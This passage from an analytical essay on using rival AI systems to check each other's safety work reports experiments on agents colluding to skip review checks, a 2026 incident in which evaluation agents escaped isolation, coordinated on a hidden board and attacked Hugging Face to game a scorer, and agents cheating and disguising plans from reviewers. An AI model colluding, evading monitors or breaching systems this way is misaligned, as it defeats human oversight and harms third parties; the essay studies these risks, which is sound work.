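| **A rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

In the earlier game about a flawed safety plan, a system earned the most by being the only one to speak up. Here, an agent that follows the rule loses 7.4 points, and so does its partner. Accepting earns more whatever the partner does, so the agents don't need to trust, threaten or predict each other. The outcome benefits them both and defeats the check, but each has a separate incentive to accept. The 93.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems could sustain a conspiracy when one of them would gain by exposing it.

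An obvious remedy is to punish an agent heavily for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues calculate how heavy the punishment would have to be. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty *λ* for accepting incorrect work. If the partner is right with probability *p*, accepting without the log is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*) on average, and rejecting is worth 1 − 2*p*. Accepting pays better unless *λ* is at least

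(4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

If the partner is right 87% of the time (*p* = 0.87), the penalty has to exceed about 11. It has to reach 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. It therefore gets harder to make agents check each other as they get better at their work.

The ten models fit this pattern loosely. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, the five models that solved the most tasks colluded in 77% of episodes on average, and the other five in 49%. But all ten models had fairly similar success rates, and Gemma 4 31B colluded in only 14% of episodes despite solving 86% of its tasks, so other differences between the models must matter too.

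The same problem could arise with safety plans. If most submitted plans are sound, a reviewer that approves everything will usually be right, and feedback on its past verdicts will train it to approve plans without checking them, including the rare flawed plan that may matter most.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depends on whether they have received the complete log. An agent with the complete log gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without it, an agent gains nothing for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, even if the work is correct, so rejecting is better however reliable the partner is. Always rejecting isn't the best strategy, though, because an agent could earn more by obtaining the log and judging the work.

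The agents still saw the original points and feedback during play, and only the training signal changed. The researchers also rewarded each agent for solving its own task. Without this reward, a version trained only as a reviewer saw its success rate on the task fall from 85.8% to 80.8%.

Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. Collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, while task success hardly changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). The result held when they reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

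The trained agents were told they were wrong more than three times as often as the untrained agents, because they kept rejecting. But after this feedback they relaxed the rule in their notes only 32% of the time, compared with 78% for the untrained agents. When they did write such a note, they acted on it in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained agents.

The most useful test for Drexler's question is probably the one that paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, even though its partner did so in 69%. If both reviewers must sign off, one that follows the rule is usually enough to keep the check working.

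The result comes from one model, one game and groups of two agents. It is also less complete in the version where the agents can send the whole log. There, even by a lenient measure that ignores formatting differences, the trained agents accepted work without the complete log in 21% of verdicts, down from 35%.

A larger limit is that the method requires evidence a program can recognize. A program can confirm that a reviewer received a complete log or that a set of tests passed, but not that the reviewer understood a theory of an agent's motives. Once the log has arrived, the trainer also needs to know the true answer to reward a correct verdict. The method can therefore teach a system to insist on seeing the evidence, but by itself it doesn't make the system report honestly what it finds. A system with an outside stake in a flawed plan could ask for every document, find the flaw, and approve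 the plan anyway.

### New partners and old habits

Another possible remedy is to replace an agent that has begun to collude. Cahyono tested this by erasing one agent's memory after a pair had begun colluding, which in effect gave the other agent a new partner. When the reward had also stopped, the agents that kept their memories still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. The agents whose memories were erased never did, so the pairs stopped colluding.

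When the reward continued, the newcomers gradually learned to accept. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. These runs don't quite test Drexler's advice to use unlike systems, because he also wanted the systems' objectives to conflict, and these agents shared every point they earned.

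Erasing both agents' entire memories ended the collusion, but Cahyono also tried deleting only the past messages, only the private notes, or only the reasons given for past verdicts. Across three models, collusion continued in eight of these nine cases. A developer who restarts a system but gives it a file of its earlier reasoning may therefore revive the collusion.

Cahyono's most reassuring result came when he removed the original obstacle by letting the agents send complete logs. He planted faulty work for one of them to review, and the agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Apparently they had only stopped insisting on a check they couldn't carry out, and hadn't been trying to get bad work approved. So the game is better evidence of how agents can stop enforcing a check than of whether AI systems would conspire to hide a flaw.

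### Plans to collude that come to nothing

A private channel gives agents a more direct opportunity to conspire. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audited 19 models on tasks for groups of agents to solve together, such as dividing up software jobs or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. The agents normally discuss the task on a public channel. The researchers also gave two of them a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only the public one.

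The researchers looked for collusion in the agents' actions and messages. They used the actions to calculate how close each agent came to the best result available to it, and whether the pair did better than the rest of the group by this measure. They had another language model read the messages and rate the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

| Models in which the private channel increased the signs of collusion | In actions | In messages (by at least 1 point) |
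|---|---|---|
| **Pair had no instruction to favor itself** | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| **Researchers told the pair to maximize its joint reward** | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first row suggests that more than half the models collude without being asked, mostly without leaving traces in their messages, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that models collude when told to. The "actions" column counts any increase, however small. If the private channel had no effect and each model's score went up or down at random, 11 or more of the 19 would go up about a third of the time, while 15 or more would go up only about 1% of the time. The private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

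The study also found "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude in their messages but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. Across the 19 models, ratings of the messages were almost unrelated to the advantage the pair gained. A judge who reads only the messages could therefore accuse a harmless pair or miss a harmful one.

Some of the failures seem to come from poor coordination. In one set of tests, colluding agents tried to influence the others by claiming authority or trading favors. In some groups, the colluders all went after the same task and so did worse than if they had not tried to collude. More capable systems would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so the gap between plans and actions in current agents is little reassurance about superintelligent ones.

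In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of department agents. In Drexler's arrangement, a system that summarizes the critics' reports for busy people would hold a similar position. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion, but in these experiments the researchers always knew which agents to suspect.

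### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents colluded while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to communicate and got online, and many of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

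OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

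Most of the agents began with a task they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat, dividing the work among themselves. While it was active, one agent with an unusually large budget sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

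The two accounts differ somewhat about the motive. OpenAI says one main motive was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a summary published under the same title a day later, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents cited the second motive most often in their reasoning about joining the attack. Both motives amount to cheating on a test, and Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

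The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed. They had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, but OpenAI's version did not.

### Who joined, who refused, and who reported

Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 joined the attack. Many of the other 500 were probably not running at the right time to join. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, more than 90% joined, so at most about 53 stayed out. Nearly all of the tens of thousands of other agents in the evaluation apparently stayed out because they never came across the board.

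According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that joined the attack realized it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI suspects this inclination came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Others gave in, including one that had hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company. When another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorization and carried on.

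An agent that walks away doesn't count as a reporter in Drexler's games, because the conspiracy continues without it. OpenAI doesn't mention any agent that alerted its staff. Its security monitoring detected the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. OpenAI also doesn't describe any reward for alerting staff, so the incident doesn't show what the agents would have done if they had been rewarded for exposing the others.

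The bounty calculations assume that each player cares about its own reward, but Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Sometimes these agents had little to lose, because they believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and other agents used that argument to press them. But a system that puts the group's success above its own score wouldn't betray the group for a modest bounty, so the calculations may understate the payment needed.

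### Which of Drexler's conditions were missing

Of the six conditions that Drexler expects to hinder collusion, only the large number of players was clearly present, and it didn't help.

| Condition that hinders collusion | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Many players** | About 1,200 agents used the board |
| **One defector ruins the plot** | The attack continued without those who refused |
| **Different histories, opposed objectives** | About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, and they all wanted to pass the same test |
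| **Few, limited channels** | OpenAI intended isolation, but the agents got around it |
| **Single moves, little visible** | Many agents ran for days and could read what others had done |
| **No shared knowledge of the situation** | Agents told one another their tasks, plans and results |

Having many players helps prevent collusion only when any one of them can stop it. In this case, the collusion didn't depend on any single agent's consent, so each new agent mostly added labor.

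The incident is therefore not a counterexample to Drexler's proposal, which would have set different kinds of systems against one another. But it weakens his reply to Jermyn that developers could put safety questions to systems run offline. OpenAI had tried to keep these agents offline, and they were presumably much less capable than the systems Drexler had in mind.

The episode also shows that rebuilding a system doesn't always stop unauthorized communication between agents. Agents had used an earlier board, which disappeared in early July when OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after an outage. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next evening agents had set up a new board. The tendency to look for one another was probably already part of the model, so they didn't need to remember the old board. Unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed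 to the model.

Better supervision might have stopped this early. OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to the evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. It also depends on agents reasoning in readable text and not disguising their reasoning, whereas Drexler assumed systems whose workings people can't read.

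### Investigators who had to rely on a participant

The independent investigators faced a small version of Drexler's problem. They had six days to study about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read it all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

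Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that relying on AI agents for the analysis makes their findings less certain. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. The investigators checked selected passages by hand, but had to defer to the model on a great deal. Using many copies of the model didn't provide independent opinions. The investigators also worried that reading about collusion might prompt the model to collude with the agents it was investigating. They noticed no cases of the model lying, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

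## AI systems as researchers on AI alignment: which answers can be checked

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident couldn't rule out that the model helping them was lying, but they could check any claim it made against the agents' records. Many questions about AI agency have no such records. Depending on the question, people may be able to check an answer with a program or an experiment, or they may have only further argument to go on.

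### Proofs, experiments and arguments

| Kind of answer | Example | What settles it | What a game can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal proof** | No input of up to 1,000 characters gets a forbidden command past this monitoring program | A program checks the proof | Critics who attack the definitions |
| **Experiment on existing models** | This training method makes this model lie less under pressure | People run the test | Rivals who suggest tests the method might fail |
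| **Conceptual claim about future systems** | A far more capable agent trained this way will still accept an order to shut down | Nothing, until somebody builds the agent | Most of the evidence people would have |

A proof's correctness doesn't depend on the motives of the system that wrote it, and a verifier can check even proofs too long to read by questioning isolated provers separately. But a proof is only as useful as its definitions, and Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that formal methods can't show that a definition captures the idea people had in mind. Suppose an agent counts as "accepting shutdown" if its program stops within a second of the order. An agent that has already copied itself to another machine can still meet this definition. A rival system could earn a reward for pointing this out, and people could easily confirm it.

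Players can't change the result of an experiment by agreeing with each other. People can reward each player for how accurately it forecast the result, instead of using the other players' answers as a substitute for the truth. Rivals can also suggest experiments. If one system claims that a model has become honest and another claims that the model has only learned to recognize honesty tests, people can try a test that doesn't look like one. Colluding players could still all fail to suggest the revealing experiment.

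People would have to rely on the game much more for a conceptual claim about a system that doesn't exist yet than for an answer they can check. It is also hardest to find out whether the game works for such claims, because nobody can compare its verdicts with the truth.

### When a test can score the answer

AI systems already do well at alignment research when a test can score their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. The behaviors included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

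For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method in writing before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed.

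The program scored each method by the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The program also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

A method could still have worked only on those benchmarks, so the researchers kept one benchmark secret from the agents, tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. For all ten failures, a model trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for the Petri tests also reduced the bad behavior in almost every case.

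The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Luck of that size couldn't explain the difference for deception, but the agents' chance to improve their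 ideas might explain much of it.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to the situation people would face with superintelligent systems. The early version, trained on that data, scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

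### Cheating, and failures without a test

Monitors found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an AI reviewer. The reviewers and monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they might miss the same things. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

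The secret benchmark was a better safeguard than the reviewers because it didn't depend on any system's goals. A game could add a rival system rewarded for finding situations where the trained model still misbehaves. Petri already does part of this, and people can read the conversations it produces.

But the agents can only work on failures that somebody knows how to measure. They can't measure progress on a failure that is unknown, or so rare that it seldom shows up in tests. A model that behaves well in every test and waits for a real opportunity to misbehave would get a perfect score.

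In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods also took the same basic approach of having the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. This did no harm, because the benchmarks showed which methods worked. If people had relied on agreement among the five agents instead, they would have had little more evidence than one agent's opinion.

### When the question has no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no benchmark can settle. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike the data it was meant for. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model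 use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who had worked on each question then reviewed the agents' papers.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the researchers' own. But they dropped their best ideas after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

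The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A safety report would make the same mistake if it concluded that a plan has no flaw because a few attempts to find one failed.

The agents also had AI critics, which didn't help much. One critic, which saw only the finished draft, didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the most serious ones alongside many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

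Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the critic could have recognized a good one. If a critic rejects every paper, its verdicts can't help the judge tell good papers from bad ones.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models may do better.

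The agents in the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in Anthropic's study. The standard was higher here, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. In Anthropic's study, a weak idea got a low score within hours, while the agents here had to decide for themselves which ideas deserved more work.

### Carlsmith's plan to start with what people can check

Carlsmith had drawn a similar distinction in 2025. He wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such a system can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would also meet that standard. His target is lower than Drexler's, and he expects research at the level of top experts to be much easier for people to evaluate than superhuman research.

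He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, the goal is to improve a number. In normal science, people also have to interpret experiments, but later results usually show who was right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people think and argue, and no later result shows who was right. People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker record of judging conceptual research.

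Carlsmith thinks a large part of alignment research is normal science. He would automate that part first and use the extra labor to develop better ways to check the rest, including debate and tools for reading a model's internals. He is cautiously optimistic, but he expects that a safe superintelligence will require some conceptual research that experiments can't test beforehand.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can judge such research even when nobody is lying. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, he says that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano about alignment, although he considers both of them honest. He compares AI systems to "aliens who are possibly lying" and asks how people would verify their claims. This is a serious problem for using debate to settle conceptual claims. A formal debate has stricter rules and might go better, but the experiments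 in which debate helped a weak judge used questions with known answers.

People can evaluate a piece of research or the process that produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper can usually assume that the colleague was trying to get it right. Drexler assumed that people can neither trust the AI systems nor look inside them, so people have to rely almost entirely on checking the answers.

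Carlsmith would accept research from systems that secretly pursue their own aims, but only as a temporary measure and preferably where experiments or formal methods can check it. He asks whether a team somewhat better than the best human biologists could convince the whole field that it had cured cancer when it hadn't. He leaves the question open, but thinks experiments limit sabotage much more than arguments do.

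Experiments don't prevent a system from holding back its best work, though. If Einstein had kept relativity to himself, other physicists would have had no false theory to refute. A game can help by rewarding the best answer, because a player that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. This works as long as at least one capable player tries to win.

### Mistakes without a conspiracy

AI systems could also give people a false sense of safety without meaning to, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper for the UK's AI Security Institute. They worry most about tasks that lack a clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much an experiment on today's models reveals about a more capable one.

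If people train a system by rewarding research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may be mistakes no person would make. For example, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested.

People could reach the wrong conclusion even if every study was sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe. Suppose a safe system would pass all ten studies, while a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the probability of danger starts at 50% and the studies are independent, ten passes reduce it to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case any system would pass. Then the probability of danger after ten passes is about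 17%, and more studies of the same sort would hardly reduce it.

A critic could help a great deal by identifying the shared assumption, but it won't notice an assumption it also makes. This is a reason to want different systems even if all of them are honest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle such cases, because debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument and has no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may all fail together.

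In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like these. Many physicists in the 19th century believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *AGI Ruin*, contrasting the unlimited retries that science usually gets with a first attempt that has to succeed.

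People can still test the games on conceptual questions to some extent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but the judge can't, and research that people completed after the AI systems' training data ended. They also suggest having one group of AI systems hide errors in a collection of papers while people search for the errors with another group's help. If a game fails these tests, people have good reason not to rely on it for harder questions. Passing would be weaker evidence that the game is reliable, since the players would have no stake of their own in the answers.

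### A flaw that every player wants

When people ask AI systems how to control AI agents, the systems may have a stake in the answer, and systems with opposed goals can still share that stake. Similarly, members of two rival gangs who review the plans for a prison fence would all want the fence to be weak, even if they hate each other.

Suppose systems A and B review a method for controlling agents like themselves. If the method works, each gets 0. If it fails, they fight for control of the future, and the winner gains 100 while the loser loses 50. With an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 from a flawed method. Both therefore want people to adopt it, even though they would then fight each other.

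This changes if one of them expects to lose. If B's chance of winning is only 20%, its expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so it prefers a method that works. In this example, any system with less than a one-third chance of winning would side with the people. Conflicting goals therefore help most when some players have reason to fear what the others would do without human control. But if A can credibly promise B a peaceful share worth 20, B prefers the flawed method again. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to make this kind of deal.

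Whether a rival system would report a flaw also depends on who could exploit it. If B discovers that A has a secret phrase that turns off the monitoring program, B has a strong reason to report it. But if the flaw is a test of motives that any capable agent can pass by pretending, all the players might want to keep it. Agreement among rival systems that a plan is sound is therefore better evidence against hidden advantages for one of them than against weaknesses that all of them could exploit. Mistakes in a general theory of how to control agents seem more likely to be weaknesses of the second kind.

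One possible response is to ask the players how to control a different system, such as a more capable successor. A successor with other goals might threaten them too, so they could have an interest in finding a method that works. Carlsmith makes the related point that AI systems that escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. But a system that wants the solution might still not want people to have it, since a method that controls its successor might also control the system itself.

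The shared stake does less damage when people can check the answer. The players can't make an invalid proof valid. They might keep quiet about an experiment that would expose a flaw in an empirical claim, but a person could still think of it. With a conceptual claim, they could influence both the arguments people hear and the standards people use to judge those arguments.

### Systems that have to think about deception

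Yudkowsky's worry about systems that have to think about one another's deceptions extends to all alignment research. He says a system that works on alignment has to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways AI systems could fail. The same knowledge would help it manipulate people or get around their safeguards.

Carlsmith reports a related worry from Nate Soares, another pessimist about alignment. To do some kinds of research well, a system may have to keep asking what it is really trying to achieve, and this could change its goals.

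Yudkowsky preferred a single-purpose engineering system with an alarm for thoughts about minds. He held that if the alarm ever sounds, people should abandon the whole line of research, not just interrupt the thought and continue. If the alarm catches 95% of such thoughts, the chance that it misses at least one of twenty is about 64%. People couldn't use an alarm like this in a game about deception, because the players would be thinking about minds the whole time.

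Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous topics than narrower kinds of science. But the training data of frontier models already covers these topics, and he thinks the additional risk of using the models for alignment research is worth taking. His argument seems reasonable for the near-human-level systems he discusses, but it is less reassuring for superintelligent players, because a game that rewards them for finding deceptions also gives them practice in working out which deceptions succeed.

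Yudkowsky has discussed an alternative, using AI to find biological treatments that would make adults more intelligent, so that people could do the alignment research themselves. This requires a system that understands biology rather than minds, but he thinks even this approach would probably be fatal.

Drexler's own plan is to use bounded design work and simulated attacks to build strong physical defenses first. It relies on the defenders acting before any attacker, so that they could gather large resources in advance and limit what a later attacker could obtain. More capable systems could then make any plans, but with limited effect.

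This plan largely replaces the question of how to make a powerful agent safe with that of how to limit the damage it could do. Some of the answers would be much easier to check. People can test whether a piece of equipment works, and if a simulated attack gets through, they can study how it happened without having to understand the attacker's motives.

But the systems that design the attacks still have to reason about hostile opponents, so the plan doesn't fully avoid the dangerous subject. The defenses would also have to stop attackers more capable than any available for the exercises. If every simulated attack fails, the defenses may be strong enough, or the attackers may not have been clever enough. Attackers that benefit from weak defenses might also fail on purpose.
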